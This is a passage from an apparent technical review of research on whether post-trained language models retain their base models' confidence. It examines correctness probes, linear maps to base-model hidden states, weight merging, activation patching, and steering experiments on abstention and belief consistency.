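| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence and the probe had almost the same ECE, but the probe's resolution was about 60% higher. Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because its recalibrated numbers stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, none of those numbers exceeded 50%. Agreement had the best Brier score and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but choosing a signal by ECE would have ruled it out because its ECE was the worst of the three.

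### Errors the model makes every time

Training on a good probe's estimates can also improve the confidence a model states. Xi and colleagues took samples of Qwen3-14B's reasoning and answers, replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited texts. On the three unfamiliar factual sets, the resulting model had an average ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.542 and 0.715 for the original post-trained model. Without the replacement, the same training gave an ECE of 0.522.

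For comparison, they trained other students to state how often the model had answered each question correctly in 20 samples. Those counts were closer to the model's true accuracy than the probe's scores were, but the students trained on them had an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar sets. Students trained on the probe's scores also reproduced their labels more closely than students trained on the counts did. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the hidden states. The students started from the base model, so this explanation assumes, as Xi and colleagues acknowledge, that the base and post-trained models share the relevant features. The result is weak evidence that post-training preserves some features, but these could be as general as the topic of the question.

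The probe and the student both failed on mistakes the model made consistently. Xi and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the options in four different orders, and fitted a new probe to questions of this kind. They grouped the questions by whether the model's usual answer stayed the same across the four orders.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
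| Same right answer every time | 98.7% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| Answer depends on the order | 42.0% | 85% | 57% | 62% |
| Same wrong answer every time | 4.4% | 89% | 67% | 69% |

(The accuracies are the original model's, and the student's were similar.) The probe was more confident in the settled errors than in the answers that changed with the order, even though the settled errors were right far less often. This is a serious fault in a correctness probe, but it might not be one in a measure of credence, because a person with a settled misconception is confident in it too. A measure of the base model's credence should be high wherever the base model shared the misconception.

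But a probe could also give 67% because the model usually gets about two thirds of similar questions right. An average near 67% fits a general estimate of difficulty as well as it fits a mixture of strong and weak beliefs. Xi and colleagues would have needed the base model's probabilities for the same wrong answers to distinguish these explanations.

### A probe may do the estimating itself

The York example shows how little a probe needs from the network. Suppose the hidden state encodes how famous the subject of a question is (f, from 0 to 1) and whether the question asks for an exact date (d, either 0 or 1). A probe could learn to compute the log-odds that an answer is right as 3f − 2d − 0.5. It would give 92% to an answer about a famous subject when no date is needed (f = 1, d = 0), and 8% to a date for an obscure one (f = 0, d = 1). These probabilities might be well calibrated even if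 neither appears anywhere in the network. The network would have represented fame and dates, and the probe would have learned from the answer key how they relate to accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the same disagreement labels as the probe, using only the question's words, weighted by how distinctive each one was. At the earliest layer where the probe became informative, it did no better than this classifier in nine of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. The probe's early signal may therefore reflect only that questions with certain words are hard.

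At its best layer, the probe beat the word-based classifier in all 11 combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against about 0.81. Choosing the best of 21 depths inflates the probe's scores somewhat. On grade-school mathematics, where the words in the question were little help in prediction, the word-based classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and the best probes between 0.68 and 0.75. Hidden states seem to carry information about difficulty beyond the question's vocabulary, but that information could still be about the question rather than the answer.

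A credence belongs to a particular answer. If a model has a credence of 60% in York and 30% in Glasgow, a probe that reads credences should return 60% when the model answers York and 30% when it answers Glasgow. A probe that estimates the question's difficulty would return much the same number for both. Xi and colleagues tested how well their probe ranked different answers to the same question. Its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, far below its scores across questions. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. Most of the probe's success came from identifying which questions the model could answer.

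The forecasting results support the same conclusion. Sarfati and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning or an answer. The AUROC rose as the model reasoned, but the probes had most of their ability to rank answers before the reasoning began. The prompts contained news articles, and the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the right answer, and about 30% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles seemed to settle the question. A forecaster could use that cue to estimate confidence, but the cue need not itself be a confidence estimate.

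Information that is easy to decode from hidden states can also have little to do with whether the answer is right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic problems. A linear probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but among the corrupted chains it was close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer. They had trained the probe to detect corruption, so one trained on final answers might have done better. Still, detecting a planted error does not establish that a probe has found the model's confidence in its conclusion.

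### How far simplicity and transfer go

Researchers who interpret probes as evidence of self-knowledge can reply that a linear probe is too simple to work out the answer to a trivia question, so the network must have done most of the computation. They can also cite Xi and colleagues, who found that a probe with an extra layer was not consistently better than the linear one, which suggests that the useful information was already in a simple form.

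This reply does rule out a probe that solves the questions for itself. It doesn't rule out one that estimates their difficulty, because a weighted sum of topic, fame and question type is exactly what a linear probe can compute. The word-based classifier was linear too. Fitting probes to shuffled labels, as Sarfati and colleagues did, gave results near chance and so excluded some errors in the procedure. But shuffling breaks the link between difficulty and correctness as well, so it can't show which of the two a successful probe relies on. (Control tasks can test how much a probe learns by itself.)

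Transfer to new questions is a better argument. Xi and colleagues' probe remained accurate on EntityQuestions, and Kale reports transfer between datasets within the same domain. A probe that had only learned which topics in TriviaQA were easy should fail when the topics change. But all of these factual datasets ask about people, places and events, so a probe that estimated difficulty from the subject's fame could also transfer.

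The probe's transfer from trivia to MATH-500 is harder to explain by fame, which has little to do with whether a model can solve an equation. The AUROC of 0.864 there suggests that the probe had picked up something more general. This could be an internal estimate of success or traces of hesitation in the reasoning, since Xi and colleagues read the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning. When they predicted correctness from visible signs such as the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations and the stated confidence, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, below the probe's 0.948, so these signs do not account for all of the probe's success there. The probe's probabilities were also poorly calibrated on MATH-500, which weakens the case that it reads a credence in the answer directly, since one would then expect 80% to mean roughly the same thing in both subjects.

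Even a general estimate of success could have arisen during post-training. Two of the studies allow a comparison before and after some training, but neither settles whether it did. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, probes predicted disagreement among a model's own answers. The best probes for the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.879 on questions about well-known subjects, 0.936 and 0.863 on less-known ones, and 0.840 and 0.853 on a set of deliberately difficult questions. Both versions clearly contained information about this disagreement. But each version had a probe with its own weights, tested on that version's answers, so similar scores don't mean the two versions were uncertain about the same things.

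Sarfati and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B before and after further reinforcement learning on mathematics, which also trained it to state its confidence. On new competition problems, the probes had AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.929. The starting model already had a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, so it was probably not a base model in the sense used here. Sarfati and colleagues warn that their results "do not establish training-invariant correctness representations", because the probe's training problems overlapped with those used in the reinforcement learning.

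A more direct test for masking would fit the probe to the base model's own states or probabilities instead of to an answer key.

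## Can the base model's own probabilities be read back from the post-trained model?

A correctness probe is trained on an answer key, so nothing in its training leads it to reproduce the base model's mistakes. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with the base model itself. It trains a linear map from the post-trained model's hidden states to the base model's hidden states on the same text, then reads a confidence from the mapped states. If post-training only masks the base model's credences, such a map might be able to recover them.

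### Re-scoring and mapping

Tan and colleagues tested the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 2 7B, all of which have public base versions. The models answered short factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Another language model graded the free-form answers as right or wrong. The researchers checked 100 of these answers by hand, and its verdict differed from theirs on one.

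Their measure of confidence in an answer is the average probability of its tokens. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is

c = (1/n) × Σ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

with the sum running over all n tokens. In the simpler of their two methods, which I will call re-scoring

The post-trained model writes an answer. The researchers then feed the question and the answer to the base model and record the probability it gives to each token.

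Re-scoring means running the base model on every answer, whereas the other method needs the full base model only during training. Using up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, the researchers ran both models on the same text and recorded the post-trained model's final-layer hidden state h and the base model's final-layer state h* at each token of the answer. They then chose a matrix W and a vector v to minimise the average of

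‖(Wh + v) − h*‖²,

the squared distance between the mapped state and the base model's real one. To get a confidence for a new answer, they apply the map to the post-trained model's state and pass the result through the base model's output layer, a matrix U that turns hidden states into logits:

softmax(U(Wh + v)).

This gives a probability for each token of the answer, and the confidence is again their average. The map doesn't affect what the post-trained model writes, and neither method uses correct answers.

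Re-scoring can't be evidence of masking, because its probabilities come from the base model. *SupportCal* (2026), a related method that fits a temperature to the base model, accordingly treats the base model as an external source of calibration. Re-scoring is relevant here because it provides the target probabilities for the map.

The target is also not quite a credence under the working definition, because it averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, and it leaves out other wordings of the same answer. Suppose the base model gives the three tokens of a name probabilities of 20%, 95% and 98%. The product is 19%, but the average is 71%, because the later tokens are easy to guess after the first. The average comes close to the credence only on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

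### Calibration on five datasets

These are the expected calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted temperature is the only correction in the table that uses correct answers.

| | No correction | Fitted temperature | Map | Re-scoring by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.209 | 0.187 |
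| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

On TriviaQA, the map removed most of the calibration error for Llama and for Olmo 2, whose ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.031. It worked less well for Qwen2.5-7B, where ECE fell from 0.341 to 0.139, though re-scoring also left an ECE of 0.112. The larger Qwen base models were better calibrated, and the map worked better for their post-trained versions. For the 72B model, it lowered ECE from 0.209 to 0.050, compared with 0.044 for re-scoring.

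Tan and colleagues also trained a map for the Olmo 2 checkpoint from each stage of post-training. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Stage | ECE, no correction | ECE, map |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 0.163 | 0.058 |
| Then DPO | 0.196 | 0.027 |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.212 | 0.031 |

Each stage made the model's own confidence worse, but the map worked at least as well after DPO and reinforcement learning as it did after supervised tuning, so whatever the map relies on was still accessible after those later stages.

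Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost during post-training" and that a simple linear transformation can recover it. This is a reasonable claim about calibration, but the cases where temperature scaling worked had already partly supported it. Whether the base model's credences survive depends on what the transformation does beyond temperature scaling and how closely its output matches the base model's probabilities.

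### What a matrix can do that a temperature cannot

Temperature rescaling is a special case of the map. If the two models have the same output layer, setting v to zero and W to the identity matrix divided by T divides every logit by T. A full matrix can also shrink some directions in the hidden state more than others. It could lower confidence in answers about minor footballers more than in answers about capital cities, and it could change which token is most likely, which rescaling the temperature cannot do.

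The map still has to match the length of the base model's hidden states as well as their direction, because longer hidden states produce larger logits and therefore more confidence. When the researchers trained the map to match only the direction, Llama's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.613.

Results on MMLU, where the confidence measure is closest to a credence, suggest that the extra flexibility matters. Llama's Brier score was 0.150 with the map and 0.147 with re-scoring, but 0.202 with the fitted temperature. The map and the temperature had almost the same ECE, so the map must have been much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the temperature that Luo and colleagues fit to the base model scored 0.180 there. A temperature fitted with correct answers should do about as well, so the two temperature methods probably started from differently computed probabilities. The map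 still does better than the better temperature, but the true size of its advantage is uncertain.

On TriviaQA the order is reversed. Llama's Brier score was 0.170 with the fitted temperature, 0.172 with re-scoring and 0.185 with the map. All three had an ECE below 0.04, so miscalibration explains little of the difference. The map's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the base model's did, while the post-trained model's own probabilities, once rescaled, separated them as well as the base model's.

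The researchers also tested whether each correction carries over to new questions by training it on one of the four factual collections and testing it on another. Moving to a new collection raised the ECE of fitted temperatures by 0.089 on average and 0.216 at most, but left the map's average ECE almost unchanged. They explain that a fitted temperature depends on how often the model is right on the collection used to fit it, so a temperature that suits TriviaQA leaves the model overconfident on harder questions.

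This favours masking, which requires a single rule for all questions. But the comparison measures only how much each method got worse, and the map was less well calibrated to begin with. For Llama, the map's ECE averaged about 0.20 over the four collections even when it was tested on the collection it was trained on. Adding the reported increase to the temperatures' original ECE gives an average of between 0.15 and 0.18 on new collections, depending on how the researchers averaged. So the temperatures were probably still better calibrated than the map after the move.

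### How good a copy is it?

ECE compares confidence with correctness, so a copy of the base model's probabilities can have a lower ECE than the original. This happened when Tan and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small three-layer network. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the network's ECE was 0.050, compared with 0.112 from re-scoring. If the base model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was 11.2 points above the accuracy, while the network's average was within 5 points of it. In that case, the two averages differ by at least 6 points, and the network scored better because its outputs differed from the probabilities it was supposed to copy.

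For Llama on the same questions, the nonlinear map did much worse than the linear one, with an ECE of 0.153. The researchers report that the nonlinear maps had a slightly lower ECE on average, which is a fair summary for an engineer who wants calibrated confidence. But average ECE doesn't measure fidelity to the base model, because departing from the base model lowered ECE in one case and raised it in another.

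Natural Questions provides better evidence that the map copies the base model's confidence. Llama's base model was poorly calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.246, and the map's ECE was almost identical at 0.249. A map that had only learned to produce sensible confidence would probably not be as badly calibrated as the base model. Across the five datasets, Llama's ECE from re-scoring ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, and the map's ECE was within about 0.02 of it on each. The match was looser for Qwen, whose map had an ECE of 0.409 on SQuAD, compared with 0.322 for re-scoring.

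It is still unclear what the map reproduced. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on short factual answers when they added up the probability of every wording of an answer. The base model's poor calibration on Natural Questions may therefore come from averaging token probabilities, which inflates confidence in long names, or from asking it about answers that another model chose. If so, the map reproduced a flawed measure of the base model's confidence, and a close match would be weaker evidence about its credences.

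Two models can also have equal ECEs but disagree widely on individual questions, as models A and C do in the ten-question example. The researchers had both the map's and the base model's confidence in every test answer, but they report neither the correlation between the two nor the average difference.

Instead, they show a two-dimensional plot of hidden states from 2,500 TriviaQA examples. The mapped states overlap with the base model's states, while the post-trained model's original states lie apart from both. However, the two sets can overlap completely even when each mapped state is far from the base model's state for the same example, and matching only the average position and spread of the states could produce a similar plot.

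They also show that answers above any confidence threshold from 50% to 95% are more often right with the map than without it. Lower confidence can have this effect by itself, because fewer answers then pass the threshold. Comparing equal numbers of accepted answers would have tested the ranking better.

### Where the recovered number could come from

Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so the map W has about 16.8 million weights. A correctness probe on the same states has about 4,100, and a temperature is a single number. Despite its size, W didn't just memorise its training questions, since it also worked on new ones.

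However, the map may only estimate how hard a question is, as a correctness probe can. From 10,000 examples, it could learn the base model's usual confidence on each kind of question and lower the post-trained model's confidence to match. Its output would resemble the base model's confidence on average, without recovering the probability the base model assigned to any particular answer.

Tan and colleagues report no control, such as mapping an unrelated model's states onto Llama's in the same way. If an unrelated model's states also yielded Llama's confidence, the map's success would not show that anything had survived from Llama's own base model. This could happen because similar questions tend to be hard for models trained on similar text. Luo and colleagues had already found that base models from other companies were good enough to set a temperature for GPT-4o.

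### What post-training changes inside the network

Training a map makes it hard to distinguish what the network contains from what the map has learned. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, avoided this problem by moving hidden states and directions unchanged from one version of a model to the other. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its hidden state at one layer and token with the state from the true one, and measured how far this moved the answer from "false" towards "true". They repeated this at every layer and token to find where the network handles the relevant fact. For Llama, the resulting patterns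 in the base and post-trained versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

They then moved states between the two versions. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained model could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

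In a second experiment, the researchers averaged the hidden states for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for truth. The base model's direction classified statements in the post-trained Llama about as accurately as the post-trained model's own direction did. The base model's direction was right on 95.9% of statements about cities and 80.9% of scientific statements, compared with 94.7% and 82.5% for the post-trained model's own. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the post-trained model's answers about as effectively as adding or subtracting its own.

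Refusal directions didn't transfer the way truth directions did. Adding the post-trained Llama's refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in a test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The method can therefore detect changes in a model's representations, which makes the similarity of the truth directions more convincing.

This is better evidence of continuity than a trained map, but it concerns easy statements. A network can keep the direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in China" while losing the difference between a credence of 60% and one of 80%. The researchers measured how often the direction put a statement on the correct side and how well it changed answers. They did not check whether each uncertain statement sat equally far along the direction in the base and post-trained models.

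They also looked for the cause of the change in confidence, starting with entropy neurons. These neurons are near the end of the network and have large output weights but little direct effect on which token ranks first. They change the scale of all the logits together, much as a temperature does. If post-training had altered these neurons, that change would have been a simple mechanism for masking the base model's credences.

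Du and colleagues picked ten entropy neurons in each model by the size of their weights and how evenly those weights affect the vocabulary. In each of five pairs of base and post-trained models, the two models shared eight to ten of these neurons, and the shared neurons' weights had hardly changed. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence, and leave its cause open.

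A comparison of weights isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a neuron with unchanged weights will respond differently if its input from earlier layers changes. Post-training could still raise confidence by changing the input to these neurons. The researchers didn't compare how active the neurons were or test what happened without them.

There is some evidence that post-training changes earlier layers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer on MMLU, and describes a complex drift in the intermediate layers that correcting the output alone cannot address. This drift makes it less likely that post-training only rescales the final logits. The credences may still survive, because a network can carry the same information in a different form.

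### Averaging the weights

Another way to bring calibration back is to change the network itself. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights of base and post-trained models without any further training. In its simplest form, the merged model has the weights

(1 − λ) × base weights + λ × post-trained weights,

so that λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the post-trained one. Their main results use a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, with very similar outcomes. The table shows accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

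| λ | Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | Gemma 3 12B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 32.7% | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 36.5% | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 37.7% | 0.064 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 37.7% | 0.191 |

An equal blend halved Gemma's ECE and was more accurate than either model in the blend. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a network into a narrow region of low loss where it is very confident, and that merging moves it back towards a broader region, recovering the base model's uncertainty. They offer this as an interpretation and did not measure the shape of either region.

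Merging the two models can't show that the base model's credences survived post-training, because merging puts the base model's weights back in. Suppose post-training had destroyed every credence and left a network that gives 99% to all its answers. The merged model would still turn into the base model as λ, the weight on the post-trained model, approached zero, so its calibration would have to return at some point. Averaging the two models' outputs has the same problem. If the base model gives one answer 60% and another 90%, and the post-trained model gives both 99%, the averages are about 80% and 95%, and they differ only because the base model's probabilities do.

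The Llama results face the same objection, because moving a model back towards its base model requires the base model's weights. Moving only a tenth of the way back removed nearly all of the added ECE without reducing accuracy, which could mean that post-training's effect on confidence is shallow. But the same step also cut the model's score on a test of following explicit instructions from 73.0% to 39.2%. Such an abrupt change might come from the weights or from some difference in how the researchers tested the merged and released models, for instance in the chat format.

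Hu and colleagues also exaggerated the difference between base and post-trained weights for Gemma 3 12B. If that difference mainly raised confidence, exaggerating it should have left the model at least as confident. Instead, average confidence fell. It was about 93% at λ = 1, assuming overconfidence at every level. At λ = 2, ECE on MMLU-Pro rose to 0.672 and accuracy fell to 11.6%, so average confidence was at most about 79%. Networks often break down when researchers push their weights this far, so the result doesn't rule out simple sharpening within the normal range.

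Merging does show that the two networks remain closely related. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces one that works badly, because the same weight plays a different role in each. But every blend of the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B was at least as accurate on MMLU-Pro as the weaker of the two. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that the post-trained network can still use the base model's representations, and it suggests that post-training probably did not replace the network's knowledge wholesale. A network could still keep nearly all of its knowledge and lose its finer distinctions between likely and very likely answers, since these are only a small part of what it has learned.

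## Does the post-trained model act on the confidence found inside it?

Even if a linear map recovered the base model's probability for every answer, the post-trained network might not use those probabilities. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the output, so it is unlikely to erase a credence that no longer affects the output. The credence could stay in the hidden states after the later layers have stopped responding to it.

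### A used credence and an idle trace

Suppose a researcher can read two numbers between 0 and 1, u and v, from a network's hidden state, and v is exactly the base model's credence. The later layers set the log odds of answering a question, as opposed to declining it, to 6u − 3. Lowering u from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore cuts the chance of answering from 92% to 8%. Making the same change to v while holding u fixed has no effect, so the network doesn't use v, even though it remains from earlier training and a probe can read it perfectly.

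If u and v usually rise and fall together, v will also predict when the model answers, so only an intervention on v can show that it has no effect on that decision. Even an intervention can mislead if it also changes u.

If the confidence found inside the model does not affect its behavior, it could still be useful to an engineer, who could read it with a probe and show it to users. But it would not explain why the model hedges or declines to answer, and its lack of influence on what the model does would make it a poor candidate for the model's own credence.

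### Declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer or abstain. They converted difficult factual questions to multiple choice with four options and put 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In the first round, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it with a temperature fitted on other questions. In a separate exchange, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Both confidence measures came from the first round, so the option to abstain could not have influenced them.

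GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option available, it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict which questions each model would decline. The table gives the pseudo-R² of each regression, which is 0 for a constant guess and 1 for perfect prediction. Every regression controls for the question's difficulty, wording and topic, and for how easily a Wikipedia search finds relevant text.

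| | Temperature | Controls only | Raw probability | Rescaled probability | Stated confidence | Rescaled and stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the controls did, but most of the variation remained unexplained. GPT-4o's rescaled probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.746. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest rescaled probability, it would have got about 80% of them right instead of 69%. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

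The rescaled probabilities predict abstention better than the raw ones, which is evidence that post-training stretched the logits rather than collapsed the credences. With only two options, GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 turns a raw probability of 99% into 75%, and 99.99% into 90%. The raw figures are so close that a regression can hardly use the difference between them, but it can use the difference between the rescaled ones. The models' decisions must therefore vary with differences that are almost invisible in the raw output, and these differences would not exist if post-training had collapsed all the credences into one.

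Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that the rescaled probability better reflects the model's internal confidence. They report that the gap remained after they standardised both measures, which they take to rule out an artefact of scale. But standardising only shifts and stretches the numbers evenly, so it can't spread out probabilities that are bunched near 100%. The log odds of the raw probability might have predicted abstention just as well, so the network need not compute anything like the rescaled probability.

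### Changing the hidden state

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed Gemma's hidden states. They chose 50 questions that the model answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred its answer. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave them a direction. They added or subtracted a small multiple of it while the model processed 500 new questions.

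Without any push, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention.

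The intervention clearly controls abstention, but it is less clear that it does so through a credence in the answer. The 50 questions differed in how close the model had come to abstaining, so the direction may represent a general willingness to answer. The 67% figure can't settle this. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than the best real one. The analysis measured the probability shift as the change in the gap between those two options, so any intervention that changed Gemma's choice would have changed the gap, whatever the cause. A direction computed from the first round, before the model could abstain, would have been better evidence.

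In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the confidence recorded in the first round still helped to predict which questions they declined. At 80% confidence, a model that followed the instruction exactly would answer until the threshold passed 80%. The fitted thresholds at which the models switched to abstaining were 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, so all four were too cautious at that confidence level. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, and the researchers had to choose a wording that worked from 20 paraphrases.

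### Two signals before the answer

Stated confidence was worse than the rescaled probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Yet in all four models, adding either measure to a regression that already included the other improved the prediction of abstention. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.43.

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for both measures in Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer. A linear probe explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the rescaled probability. The two were partly separate. The hidden state explained an extra 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the rescaled probability explained, and an extra 45 points of the variation in the rescaled probability beyond what stated confidence explained.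 At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the probes could predict neither measure. This makes it unlikely that they relied on the question's topic or difficulty, as a correctness probe might.

The same hidden states also contained information other than confidence that predicted abstention. After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, the states still predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what this extra information is. A probe trained on correctness reached only 0.59, and the part of its output that was independent of the two confidence measures did not predict abstention. If that part contained any information about which answers were right, Gemma did not use it to decide when to abstain in this task.

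Abstention in these models therefore seems to depend on at least two confidence signals, only one of which resembles the base model's credence as defined here. The signal behind stated confidence probably comes in large part from post-training, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that most base models are bad at stating their confidence as a percentage. The signal behind the answer probabilities could predate post-training, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test any base models.

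### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model has a credence, the same number should lie behind many kinds of behaviour. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain should say so when asked, decline an even-money bet on rain, and perhaps still take an umbrella. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this kind of consistency, using 500 cases in each of three domains:

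- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given basic medical and personal details from a US health survey
- whether a certain player is a werewolf, given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has been secretly assigned that role
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

The model was asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, on a verbal scale, or by choosing between ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were the same kind of decision in three framings, with four settings each: acting if the probability was above a given threshold, weighing a missed case against a false alarm, and accepting or declining a bet.

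Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes/no question j, the probability pⱼ of a yes satisfies

ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln(z/(1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0.

The log odds of a yes are a linear function of the log odds of the belief. αⱼ helps set how much belief the model needs before it says yes, and βⱼ sets how sharply it switches. With αⱼ = 2.77 and βⱼ = 2, for example, a belief of 20% gives an even chance of a yes, while 10% gives a chance of about 16% and 30% gives about 75%. Numerical answers scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale. Under the equation, the answers are independent of one another once z is known.

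After fitting the constants on one set of cases, they estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the equation also worked on a framing or domain left out of the fitting, and a single numerical answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

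The smaller models were also sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. The framing effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined for it. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

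These results are good evidence that strong models behave as if they had a degree of belief. For interpretationists, who count a system as having whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour, that may be enough. But a simple risk formula based on a patient's age and blood pressure, with a different cut-off for each question, would fit the equation perfectly. Smolin and Wilder also prompted the models to reason before each answer, so a model could write down an estimate and then base its decision on that. They did not examine hidden states, so their results don't show that a number in those states guides the answers.

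### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also examined how much the belief depends on the preceding reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities given after the same reasoning as a decision predicted it better than those given after different reasoning about the same case, which were still somewhat predictive.

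This complicates the search for a surviving credence. The working definition fixes the prompt and takes the base model's credence from the answer that follows it. A post-trained model that reasons first may start with that credence and end with another. A probe could then find a perfect match at the end of the prompt, even though the model goes on to act on a different number. (Smolin and Wilder use "base model" for the network's weights, as distinct from one conversation with it. They did not compare any model with its version before post-training.)

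### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model can also behave consistently without being able to report what its behaviour depends on. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most in their choice.

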